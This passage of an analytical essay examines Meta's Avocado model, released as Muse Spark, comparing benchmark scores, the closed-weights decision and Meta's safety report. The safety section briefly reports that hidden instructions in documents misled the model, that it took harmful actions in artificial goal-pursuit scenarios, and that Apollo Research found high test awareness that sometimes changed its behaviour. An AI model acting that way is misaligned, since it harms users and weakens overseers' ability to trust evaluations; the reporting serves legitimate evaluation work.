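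The efficiency figures are also consistent with the report. A tenfold efficiency gain over Maverick could easily produce a model that beats Gemini 2.5 but loses to Gemini 3.0. Predicting how Avocado would compare requires knowing how much compute Meta used to train it and how efficient Google's methods were.

Nothing in the reporting shows a real conflict between Fu's memo and Meta's March tests. The two would have conflicted if the tests had shown Avocado far behind in knowledge, vision or languages, compared with the same finished models that Fu had in mind. They would also have conflicted if her memo had claimed that the base model matched Gemini 3.0 in coding, unless post-training had made it worse. A result below Llama 4 would have been hardest to explain, since it would have meant that the tenfold gain had disappeared between the small tests and the large model.

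If both accounts are accurate, the most likely explanation is that Avocado's base model was sound but its post-training was unfinished or going badly. This fits Bosworth's warning about the work that remained. Fu's memo makes a pre-training fault less likely but doesn't rule one out, because a base model can pass tests of knowledge and still have a flaw that shows up only in long chains of reasoning. The SemiAnalysis researchers believed this had happened to Behemoth.

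### What Zuckerberg and Wang said in October 2026

Both men talked more freely after the success of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent (software that carries out tasks for a user), which topped Apple's chart of free apps in September 2026. On 12 October they appeared together on a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, to promote a new model called Muse Wonder. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, described Muse Wonder as the lab's first model that Meta calls frontier-class. By Meta's label, the lab reached the frontier with Muse Wonder, not Muse Spark, about 15 months after Zuckerberg's promise of July 2025.

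Zuckerberg recalled the end of 2025, when Meta was deciding how much to spend. "We haven't seen the models yet", he said, according to the transcript published by Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, although he and his colleagues were "quite excited about the progress". He was telling the story over a beer ten months later, so his wording may not be exact. But it is consistent with Bosworth's statement that the lab delivered its first models internally in January, and with the Times's sources, who said that pre-training ended at the close of the year. Two named executives have thus confirmed part of the insiders' timeline. The remark also fits the idea that the December efficiency figures came from small tests, which would explain why the executives were excited before the model was ready.

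Wang's account suggests that the first model mattered much more than Zuckerberg acknowledged. He said Li took him aside repeatedly at an executive gathering in Hawaii at the end of 2025. Witman quoted him as saying that Li warned, "this model has to work. It has to be good." She probably meant Avocado, which was in training then. Yet a month later Zuckerberg told investors that the first releases were about showing a trajectory "rather than being a single moment in time".

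Li's warning would also have given Wang a good reason to delay a weak model, even if the delay brought some bad headlines. The story is less reliable as evidence because it comes from Wang and makes the lab's later success more impressive. The article doesn't include Li's version.

Wang gave his clearest explanation of the timing to the podcaster David Senra. In Huxiu's *Alexandr Wang揭秘Muse诞生内幕* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, he said that training a frontier model takes several months and compared the sequence of stages to a production line. MSL began this work in the summer of 2025 and released Muse Spark a little over nine months after Zuckerberg announced the lab. That timeline makes the December release many employees had expected look even less realistic.

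Wang also compared research to digging for diamonds, where a few discoveries account for most of the value, and contrasted it with building a skyscraper. If that is right, any release date set in January was partly a guess, and a delay of a few weeks needs no special explanation. This view also suits Wang, whose lab had missed a date.

Wang told Senra that in February 2026, during Avocado's post-training, he and Nat Friedman, who led Meta's AI products, became absorbed in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. For several weeks they spent nearly all their spare time on it, wrote memos about it for Meta's board, and had a team build a prototype within one or two weeks. Personal agents then became one of the top priorities for the lab's models. This happened between the January decision to aim for mid-March and the reported delay. The new priority could have taken attention away from Avocado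 or changed what Meta wanted the model to do, but Wang did not say that it did either.

According to Witman, Zuckerberg recalled on the podcast that Llama 4's direction had disappointed him enough to be willing to rebuild the team. This may narrow the dispute over whether Muse Spark was built "from scratch", because Meta could have rebuilt its team and kept some of the old code. In a 25 September interview, summarized in Chinese by 龙 in *扎克伯格谈Muse*, Zuckerberg called the aftermath of Llama 4 the scariest moment and said he had thought the project was on track when it was not. He blamed himself for organizing hundreds of people in parallel, as Meta does for advertising systems, when a language model needs a small, close-knit team.

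That admission is a reason to give less weight to any chief executive's assurance about an unfinished model, even a sincere one. Zuckerberg had better access to Llama 4's results than almost anyone and still misjudged them. His prediction that Muse Spark would be "good" was more cautious, which may have made it easier to fulfill.

Wang told Senra how the lab later decided that a model was ready. For the Muse agent, it listed more than a hundred abilities and set a minimum standard for each. Many versions met about 80 of the standards but failed 20, so the lab kept working. The first to meet them all was a specially trained version of Muse Spark 1.3, a successor to the April model. The agent came out in September, and Meta may have judged Avocado differently in March. But by Wang's account, the lab was willing to hold back a model that did most things well, which is roughly what the Times's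 sources said it had done with Avocado.

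## What Meta published when Avocado came out as Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, 27 days after the Times reported that Avocado would not appear until at least May. Meta's launch posts used only the new name, but several news outlets reported that the model's code name was Avocado, in articles such as *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (Axios, 2026) and *Meta unveils Muse Spark, first model from Zuckerberg’s superintelligence team* (Vanian and Durán). The two names seem to refer to the same model, although Meta may have used "Avocado" for more than one version.

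Muse Spark takes in text, images and speech and produces text. It was Meta's first reasoning model, according to Kahn, meaning it can work through a problem in steps before it answers. Users could choose an Instant mode for quick answers or a Thinking mode for harder questions. Meta also announced a Contemplating mode, in which several copies of the model, called agents, work on the same problem in parallel, which takes more computing but not necessarily much more time. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, the agents generate solutions, refine them over several rounds and combine them into one answer.

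At launch, Muse Spark was available free in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai. Meta promised to bring it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its AI glasses "in the coming weeks", and Contemplating mode was to arrive gradually. Meta offered API access only to selected partners, in a private preview. Kahn pointed out that this made the model even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals.

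### How Muse Spark compared with its rivals

The Times's sources had said that Avocado trailed in reasoning, coding and writing. Muse Spark trailed on most of the reasoning and coding tests in Meta's benchmark table, which didn't cover writing. VentureBeat and Kahn reproduced many of the numbers. The DeepSearchQA result comes from *Life After Llama*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. For two coding tests, the rivals' scores below come from LLM Stats' *Model Comparison*. They should match Meta's, because Meta used coding results its rivals had published where it could.

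| Skill | Benchmark | Muse Spark | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 89.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.3%, GPT-5.4 92.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 92.7%, Grok 4.2 88.5% |
| Reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 42.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.5%, GPT-5.4 76.1% |
| Coding | SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 77.4% | Claude Opus 4.6 80.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.6% |
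| Coding | SWE-Bench Pro (harder repairs) | 52.4% | GPT-5.4 57.7% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a command line) | 59.0% | GPT-5.4 75.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 65.4% |
| Writing | None | | |
| Office work | GDPval-AA (a rating, not a percentage) | 1444 | GPT-5.4 1672, Claude Opus 4.6 1606 |
| Health | HealthBench Hard | 42.8% | GPT-5.4 40.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 20.6%, Claude Opus 4.6 14.8% |
| Health | MedXpertQA, with images | 78.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 81.3%, Grok 4.2 65.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 64.8% |
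| Vision | CharXiv Reasoning (charts and figures) | 86.4% | GPT-5.4 82.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 65.3% |
| Vision | MMMU Pro (visual problems from many subjects) | 80.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 83.9% |
| Vision | SimpleVQA (facts about images) | 71.3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 72.4%, GPT-5.4 61.1%, Grok 4.2 57.4% |
| Web research | DeepSearchQA | 74.8% | Claude Opus 4.6 73.7% |

The gaps in reasoning vary a lot. On GPQA Diamond, Muse Spark scored only 4.8 points below Gemini, but it missed nearly twice as many questions (10.5% against 5.7%). Its worst result was on ARC-AGI-2, where it scored more than 33 points below both Gemini and GPT-5.4.

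Contemplating mode raised Muse Spark's score from 42.8% to 50.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects. Muse Spark used no tools, such as web search, for either score. The higher score beat those of comparable Gemini and GPT-5.4 modes, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta's headline figure of 58% was for the same exam, presumably with tools. Most users did not have Contemplating mode on 8 April.

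In coding, Muse Spark was close behind on SWE-Bench Verified and far behind on Terminal-Bench, where a model must carry out a longer task by typing commands and reacting to the results. This fits the "current performance gaps, such as long-horizon agentic systems and coding workflows" that Meta admitted in its technical post. Long-horizon agentic systems are models that work through many steps with little supervision.

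No benchmark on Meta's list tests writing. GDPval-AA comes closest, since office tasks presumably involve some drafting. It uses chess-style ratings, and on the usual scale GPT-5.4's 228-point lead means graders would prefer its work about 79% of the time. They could prefer it for its research, arithmetic or formatting as much as for its prose, so the Times's claim about writing is the only one that can't be checked against Meta's numbers.

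Muse Spark's best results were in health, where Meta had worked with more than 1,000 physicians to prepare training data. It led on HealthBench Hard, which OpenAI created, so Meta had not designed the test in its own favor. However, it beat GPT-5.4 by only 2.7 points on that benchmark, and it beat Claude by 1.1 points on DeepSearchQA.

A Meta executive told Axios that Muse Spark was not a new state of the art, though it competed with the latest models on certain tasks. Durán, citing Bloomberg, reported that another unnamed executive said it was not yet as capable as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in all areas.

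The table supports the insiders' account of reasoning and coding, but not their placement of Avocado between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.0, because Meta compared Muse Spark with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model could lose to Gemini 3.1 Pro and still beat 3.0.

### The compute claim and the larger models to come

Meta's main technical claim was that its new training method could match Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". This is the tenfold gain from the December memo. Meta did not repeat the memo's more dramatic comparison with Behemoth.

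VentureBeat misread the claim as meaning that Muse Spark itself had needed less than a tenth of Maverick's compute. Meta did not disclose how much compute went into Muse Spark or how many parameters it has.

The advantage could change at scores above Maverick's. A tenfold advantage at Maverick's level might shrink to fivefold at GPT-5.4's level if the two methods' scaling curves converge, or grow to twentyfold if they diverge. The figure also covers only pre-training, not the compute used for reinforcement learning or for answering users.

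Meta also said its method was far more efficient than "the leading base models available for comparison". Like Megan Fu's memo, this comparison leaves out the strongest rivals.

In the technical post, Meta also reported "smooth, predictable gains" from reinforcement learning. The rate at which the model solved problems on one attempt and the rate at which it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts both rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. If only the first rate rises, training may be making the model more consistent at problems it could already solve. Accuracy also improved on tasks that Meta had kept out of training. If these results are right, the company had a reasonable basis for predicting the effect of more training.

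Meta also penalized the model during training for thinking too long. Muse Spark first improved by reasoning at greater length, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its reasoning again. Short reasoning matters to Meta because it wants to serve billions of people for free.

This may be what Meta meant when it called Muse Spark "small and fast by design". The company described the model as the first step on a "scaling ladder", on which each generation tests the methods before Meta trains a bigger one. It said it was already developing larger models and investing in its Hyperion data center to support them. This explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company introducing a model that trails its rivals. Without a parameter count, nobody outside Meta can tell how small Muse Spark is.

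### Why Meta kept the model closed

Meta had released the Llama models' parameters for years and was known for openness. In its launch posts, it gave no reason for keeping Muse Spark closed and said only that it hoped to open-source future versions. Other statements that day went further. Wang wrote of "plans" to do so, and Mark Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Axios reported that Meta intended to open a version of Muse Spark itself. None of these statements included a release date.

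Wang gave a reason in June, telling Bloomberg that the model "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", mainly in biology, as quoted in Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. He also said other labs were running into the same problem.

Keeping a model's parameters private makes misuse easier to prevent. When a model runs on Meta's machines, the company can block dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Meta loses those controls once people download the parameters, and someone with modest skills can then retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Meta's safety tests assumed that users had no access to the parameters, so the company would have needed further tests before an open release.

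However, Meta's own results weaken the argument. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* compares Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models on tests of the difficult steps in carrying out a chemical or biological attack. The best of them scored 56.3 on the biological tests, ahead of Muse Spark's 50.0, and tied with it at 92.0 on operational planning. Muse Spark scored higher on the chemical tests, 66.7 to 53.3. If a freely available model was already about as dangerous in biology, releasing Muse Spark's weights would have added less risk than Wang's remark implies. But these are only a few of the relevant tests, and a company can reasonably refuse to add to an existing danger.

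Biological risk also can't have been the original reason for keeping the model closed. According to the Times's sources, Zuckerberg and Wang were leaning toward a closed model in the summer of 2025, when the lab was new and had no trained model to test. The Decoder suggested a commercial motive, which is that Meta's enormous spending eventually has to pay for itself. Safety concerns may have settled the decision in favor of an option that executives already preferred for business reasons.

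Many developers objected because they had built products on Llama. A company that downloads a model can run it on its own machines, adapt it and keep using it whatever the maker later decides. VentureBeat estimated that running Llama this way cost 88% less than paying for a closed model's API, and reported 1.2 billion Llama downloads by early 2026. Some developers accused Meta of "closing the gates" as soon as it had a competitive model. Others thought the change was necessary after Llama 4 failed to win over enough developers.

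A Meta spokesperson told VentureBeat that the current Llama models would stay available, but did not say whether Meta would make new ones. *Life After Llama* called the change a significant loss for developers, since Meta had been the leading American champion of open-weight models.

### What the safety report covers

Meta published a new safety policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, on the day it released Muse Spark. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says the company will release a model only if it meets the policy's standards. The technical post referred readers to the safety report for full results, but The Decoder noted at launch that a full report was still to come. The published report is dated 28 April, almost three weeks after the release.

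Meta's own safety and security teams did most of the testing. They looked at three kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. They also measured how easily users could trick the model into breaking its rules, and how honestly it behaved.

The most serious finding was in the first category. Before adding safeguards, Meta could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, so it rated the risk "high". Its policy then required it to build safeguards and show that they worked, after which it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". On one set of dangerous biology requests, the finished system refused 98.0%, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

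Meta considered the other two risks lower, partly because the model was less capable. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Muse Spark solved 65.4% and Claude 93.0%. In tests of machine-learning engineering, Muse Spark scored 15.8, Claude 52.0 and Gemini 40.7, although Meta suspected that Claude and Gemini had memorized some winning solutions. These results are further evidence of the gap in coding and long tasks. Meta's only obvious reason to make its model look weak there was that a weaker model is easier to call safe.

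The report also shows that hidden instructions in documents or web pages misled Muse Spark in 11.7% of cases on one test, compared with 3.0% or less for the three main rivals. In artificial scenarios where harmful actions could help a model reach a goal, Muse Spark took such actions 47.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude never did. Meta considered both problems less urgent because the Meta AI assistant could not yet act on users' behalf in the ways these tests assumed.

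Outsiders had a smaller role. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes tests for behaviors including sabotage, covert actions and deliberate underperformance. It reports that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen, meaning that the model often recognized it was being tested. In Meta's own checks, the model said it suspected a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from internal ones. Meta found signs that this awareness changed the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations. An external team of human testers found a handful of ways around the safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them before the launch.

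Meta also used PropensityBench, a joint project of the University of Maryland and Scale AI, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. The test doesn't count as an outside check, because Meta's staff ran it and Meta owned 49% of Scale.

Meta also made the final judgment on risk internally. The key decision-makers were chief AI officer Wang and the director of alignment and risk, so Wang was helping to decide whether his own lab's model was safe enough to release.

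I don't think the evidence supports safety work as a major cause of Avocado's delay. Building and checking safeguards against biological misuse takes time, so it could have delayed the model, but Meta's report gives no dates for this work and mentions no postponed launch. Wang said the warning signs appeared early in training, which would have given the lab months to prepare before March. The Times's sources blamed the delay on the model's performance.

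The limited release may have saved time. Meta concentrated on the risks most relevant to a model that people could use only through its own products, and put off a full assessment of whether experts could use it to develop new biological weapons. Meta said a different kind of release in the future would trigger that assessment. Contemplating mode has a separate report, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 3 June, eight weeks after Meta announced the mode.

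### Why the model came out before May

Meta has not explained why Muse Spark appeared before May, and several explanations are compatible with each other.

The most flattering explanation for Meta is that further post-training fixed the problem. The lab had time to improve the model, since post-training had begun only in January. Meta's claim about predictable gains allows a rough estimate of the improvement. If the lab had been doing reinforcement learning at a steady pace for ten weeks by mid-March, and the gains followed the logarithm of the number of steps, another four weeks would have added roughly half as much improvement as the previous five. This is only an illustration, because labs don't train at a constant pace and much of the last month goes to testing. But it suggests a modest improvement, which fits the published scores. In April, Muse Spark still trailed in reasoning and coding,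 the weaknesses that had reportedly caused the delay.

Kahn noted that in March Meta also created an engineering group under vice president Maher Saba to build "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". The group probably started too late to help much with a model that came out within weeks.

A lower standard for release explains the remaining weaknesses better. If Meta really held Avocado back in March because it trailed rivals, and it still trailed them in April, executives must have decided that the gap was acceptable. That fits the former employee's complaint to the Financial Times about a "pretty low bar". According to the same article, critics inside Meta also thought Wang had overplayed incremental progress. These people had grievances, but Meta itself admitted that the model had gaps.

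Executives also had a good reason to accept the gap. Axios reported that Anthropic had described its powerful new model Mythos that same week and that OpenAI was finishing another, code-named Spud. If Meta had waited until May, Muse Spark would probably have looked worse by comparison, even with small improvements. Admitting the weaknesses did Meta little harm with investors. In *Meta Tries to Light a Fire in AI Market*, Peers called the release good news in light of the Times report and noted that the shares rose 6.5%, although the whole market was up strongly that day.

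Another possibility is that Meta released a different, perhaps smaller, model than the one it tested in March. This would fit Meta's emphasis on a small first model with larger ones to come, as well as the several Avocado variants that TestingCatalog found in late March. But the outlets that identified Muse Spark as Avocado did not mention a substitution. In January, well before the reported delay, Zuckerberg had also presented the first model as a modest beginning, which makes it less likely that Meta invented the "first step" story in April to cover a last-minute switch. Still, a lab can choose among several versions late in the process, and Meta has published too little about the model's size to rule out a switch.

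If Meta changed its plan, it may simply have split the release in two. The April launch covered one app and one website. On 12 May Meta updated its announcement to say it was now bringing Muse Spark "everywhere", including to WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. That date falls within the period the Times's sources gave. Perhaps the sources knew of a May date for the full rollout but didn't know that a limited launch would come first, or Meta had not yet decided on one. I find this explanation attractive because both the sources and the spokesperson who promised something "very soon" would then be right. However, no one has confirmed it, and Tan wrote about the release of the model, not its arrival in particular apps.

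Meta was preparing a launch well before 8 April. It wrote in its safety report that it gave early versions to a small percentage of users before the general release, and TestingCatalog was getting answers from Avocado variants by 2 April. If Meta had a firm plan on 12 March to launch in May, it probably dropped that plan soon afterward.

Finally, the Times report could have been wrong. It was wrong about the date, at least as a prediction, but the rest has held up fairly well. Mid-March passed without a release, and Meta's own table later put the model behind its rivals in two of the three skills the sources had named. An invented or badly confused account would be unlikely to get so much right. It would be a more ordinary mistake if people had repeated a cautious estimate until it sounded like a plan.

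I think Meta most likely accepted a model that was somewhat better than in March but still behind, and released it first where it could control the risks and fix problems quickly. The evidence is mostly indirect, because Meta has not published any test scores from March. Comparing them with April scores on the same tests would make it much easier to tell whether Meta released the model because better training had improved it or because Meta had lowered its standard.

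### The limits of Meta's own scores

Meta chose the benchmarks, ran most of the tests on its own model and decided how to present the results. After the Llama 4 episode, readers had particular reason to be careful about those results.

Meta was fair to its rivals in some respects. It set every model to its highest level of reasoning, and for many tests it used the better of the rival's published score and Meta's own measurement. Its table gave Claude 92.7% on GPQA Diamond, for example, while LLM Stats lists 91.3%. Meta also included tests on which Muse Spark did badly.

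Other comparisons are less reliable. LLM Stats lists Claude at 77.4% on the CharXiv chart test, 12 points above the figure in Meta's table. A different setup, such as access to tools, might explain the difference. With the LLM Stats score, Muse Spark would still lead Claude, but by 9 points instead of 21. Meta also acknowledged that it used its own software to test rivals' models as agents, which might not bring out their best performance.

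Meta repaired faulty tests for five of the 500 problems in SWE-Bench Verified. Google had made three of the same repairs for Gemini, so the other two could account for at most 0.4 of a percentage point, too little to affect the ranking. Meta used another AI model to grade many tests without a fixed answer format, which is common practice but introduces errors of its own.

Contemplating mode, in which several agents work together, makes comparisons even harder. LLM Stats lists Muse Spark at 58.4% on Humanity's Last Exam and GPT-5.4 at 39.8%, but Muse Spark's score is for Contemplating mode, apparently with tools, while GPT-5.4's appears to be for a single model without tools. Muse Spark scored 42.8% under those conditions, which reduces its lead from almost 19 points to 3.

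Few outsiders could repeat the tests, because Meta offered no public API. Artificial Analysis received early access, but most developers had only the Meta AI app, where extra instructions and safeguards change the model's behavior. Muse Spark refused 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity questions in Meta's tests, while the app's Instant mode refused 30.3%.

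## What outside testers found

Independent tests of Muse Spark support the Times's sources on coding and, less firmly, on writing. Overall, though, the released model did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro, the main model of the 3.0 generation, or slightly better. The sources had placed Avocado lower, between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.0.

### Who could test the model before the API opened

The model had no public API, so outside testers needed Meta's help. Artificial Analysis ran benchmarks itself with early access from Meta and published the results on release day in *Muse Spark* (2026). Vals AI, another testing company, ran its benchmarks through Meta's API and finished the same day, according to its own *Muse Spark* (2026). Arena, formerly LMArena, added the model to its text ranking on 9 April, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

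Meta could decide who tested the model first, and it ran the model for them on its own machines. It could have given testers a stronger version than ordinary users got, though there is no sign that it did. The testers still chose the questions and scored the answers.

The risk is greatest with Arena because of what happened with Llama 4. Afterward, Arena published more than 2,000 head-to-head results and added the downloadable version of Maverick to its ranking, according to a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Nobody could repeat that check on Muse Spark because it is a closed model.

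Artificial Analysis got results close to Meta's on four benchmarks, providing the kind of outside confirmation that Kahn had warned Meta's results needed. It measured 80.5% on MMMU Pro, against Meta's 80.4%, and 1427 on GDPval-AA, against Meta's 1444. On Humanity's Last Exam it measured 39.9%, about three points below Meta's figure without tools. Design for Online's *Muse Spark*, a page that republishes Artificial Analysis' scores, lists 88.4% on GPQA, about a point below Meta's figure. Artificial Analysis did not report a HealthBench Hard score, so its results don't confirm Muse Spark's lead on that benchmark.

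### Fourth place on the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis combines ten benchmarks into one score, the Intelligence Index. Version 4.0, introduced in January 2026, has four equally weighted categories: agents, programming, scientific reasoning and general ability, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. A model that trails by ten points in one category therefore loses 2.5 points overall. The new tests were harder, and the best models scored about 50, compared with 73 on the previous version.

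Muse Spark scored 52 and came fourth. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 tied for first with 57, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53, according to *Life After Llama*. Muse Spark beat Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.20 and GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, among others.

Muse Spark also used relatively few output tokens on the tests: 58 million, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's 57 million. GPT-5.4 used 120 million and Claude Opus 4.6 used 157 million, so Muse Spark came within a point of Claude's score with little more than a third of the output. This supports Meta's claim that it trained the model to keep its reasoning short. The shorter reasoning may also partly explain why Muse Spark scored below GPT-5.4.

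Vals AI ranked Muse Spark third on its own combined index, with a score of 65.66%, and placed it in the top tier "alongside Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) and GPT 5.4 (xhigh)". If those two models ranked first and second, Muse Spark beat every Gemini model on the index.

Vals AI congratulated Meta on a "standout release". Muse Spark was five points behind the leaders, so Artificial Analysis was too generous when it wrote that the model "essentially closes the gap" to the frontier in one release. In January, The Decoder had described a three-way tie between GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were only two points apart.

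### Comparing Muse Spark with both Geminis

Checking where the sources place Avocado requires scores from the same version of an index. Artificial Analysis gave Maverick 49 points in April 2025, but only 18 on the version it used for Muse Spark. Comparing the old 49 with Muse Spark's 52 would wrongly suggest that Meta had barely improved in a year. Muse Spark's own score later fell because the tests changed, although the model had not. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gives it 43 on the version in use in July, and its *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives an estimated 31 on version 4.3.2.

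Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, including benchmarks on which only some models have been tested. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's general capability to its expected score. In a simple form, a model with capability C should score 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))) on a benchmark of difficulty D, where *a* determines how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Fitting all the curves together places every model on one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

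The table compares the models on both indexes. The Epoch scores come from data of 1 September 2026, with 90% confidence ranges in brackets.

| Model | Release | Artificial Analysis, version 4.0 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 18 | 133.0 (128.5–135.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | – | 144.6 (142.6–147.3) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 48 | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) |
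| **Muse Spark** | April 2026 | 52 | 152.6 (150.7–156.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 53 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 57 | 154.6 (152.5–157.1) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 57 | 156.5 (154.6–158.4) |

Muse Spark scored four points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index, which put it above the range the Times's sources gave. Gemini 3 Pro's score dates from January and Muse Spark's from April, but the scale seems to have changed little in between. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* listed the same scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in February that they had in April.

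Some of the four-point lead may come from Gemini 3 Pro's tendency to guess. Version 4.0 of the index includes a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers and lets a model decline to answer. Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly than its rivals but rarely declined to answer the rest. VentureBeat reported a hallucination rate of 88%, compared with 58% for Claude Opus 4.5. If Meta's internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing did not penalize guessing, Gemini 3 Pro would have looked stronger on them than on the index.

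Muse Spark scored between two Gemini models on Epoch's scale, half a point below Gemini 3 Pro and eight points above the first Gemini 2.5 Pro. The confidence ranges of Muse Spark and Gemini 3 Pro overlap almost entirely. Muse Spark's range is wider than most, perhaps because it had no public API and fewer benchmark results were available. Some of the results Epoch used may have been Meta's own.

On both indexes, Muse Spark scored far above Gemini 2.5 Pro and Maverick and roughly level with Gemini 3 Pro. The indexes give different estimates of how far it trailed the frontier. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February, was apparently the first model to score more than 52 on version 4.0, which would put Meta two months behind. On Epoch's scale, Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to reach Muse Spark's level, almost five months earlier.

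Gemini 3.0 was also no longer Google's best model by the time of the Times report. Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro three weeks earlier, on 19 February, and it scored nine points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index. If the sources placed Avocado correctly, it was further behind Google's best model in March than the comparison with Gemini 3.0 suggested.

### Reasoning, coding and writing

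A combined score can hide the three weaknesses the Times's sources named, but outside results allow at least one comparison with both Gemini models in each of those areas.

| Skill | Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Muse Spark | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam (Artificial Analysis) | Below 39.9% | 39.9% | Below 39.9% |
| Coding | SciCode (Artificial Analysis) | About 46% or less | 51.5% | 56% |
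| Writing | Creative writing, rank on 22 November 2026 (Arena) | 61st | 28th | 14th |

Compared with the sources' description, the released model did best in reasoning. Artificial Analysis wrote that Muse Spark trailed only Gemini 3.1 Pro (44.7%) and GPT-5.4 (41.6%) on Humanity's Last Exam. So it must have beaten both older Gemini models and every Anthropic model that Artificial Analysis had tested. It also came fifth on CritPt, a set of physics research problems, though it got only 11% correct.

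In its 12 May post *The top 5 labs in Text Arena rankings by category*, LMArena ranked Meta third among AI companies for text but noted that Muse Spark lagged on mathematics, longer queries and expert questions (roughly the hardest 5.5% of what users ask). Those results, together with Muse Spark's poor score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in Meta's own table, suggest that its reasoning was uneven, able to match the best models on difficult academic questions but weaker on unfamiliar problems.

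The evidence on coding fits the sources' account much better. SciCode consists of programming problems from scientific research. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that Gemini 3 Pro scored 56%, more than ten points above the previous record, so every earlier model, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, must have scored about 46% or less. Design for Online lists Muse Spark at 51.5%, which is between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, where the sources had placed Avocado.

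Muse Spark also trailed the newest models on Artificial Analysis' separate Coding Index, scoring 47 against 57 for GPT-5.4, 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 51 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *Life After Llama*. If that index covers the same tests as the main index's programming category, the ten-point gap with GPT-5.4 accounts for 2.5 points, or half, of Muse Spark's overall deficit against that model.

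Users who judged websites and apps were more impressed. Arena's Code Arena asks people to compare working pages built by two models. Muse Spark entered that ranking in seventh place on 22 April, above both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, according to LMArena's *Muse Spark debuts at #7 in the Code Arena*. The two kinds of result are compatible because people judging a web page reward attractive design and features that work on the first try, while SciCode requires exact answers. Meta's internal tests may have resembled either. Arena removed the model from the coding ranking on 18 June.

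Results in April were mixed on tasks that require a model to act over many steps. Muse Spark trailed GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks. On GDPval-AA, which covers office work, it scored 1427, more than 200 points below GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 107 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the usual chess-style rating scale, that lead means graders would prefer Muse Spark's work to Gemini's about 65% of the time.

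The April Muse Spark's gap to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 grew from five points to eight when Artificial Analysis changed its tests. On the version in use in July, GPT-5.4 scored 51 and Muse Spark scored 43. That version also included a newer edition of GDPval-AA, which may account for some of the change.

METR, a nonprofit that studies how well AI systems carry out long tasks, could have provided a useful check on this weakness. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists results added for GPT-5.4 on 10 April and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 15 April, but none for Muse Spark in updates through 8 May. The missing result is not evidence against the model, since METR has limited capacity, gives priority to evaluations that inform judgments about the risks of autonomous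 AI, and had also not measured Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

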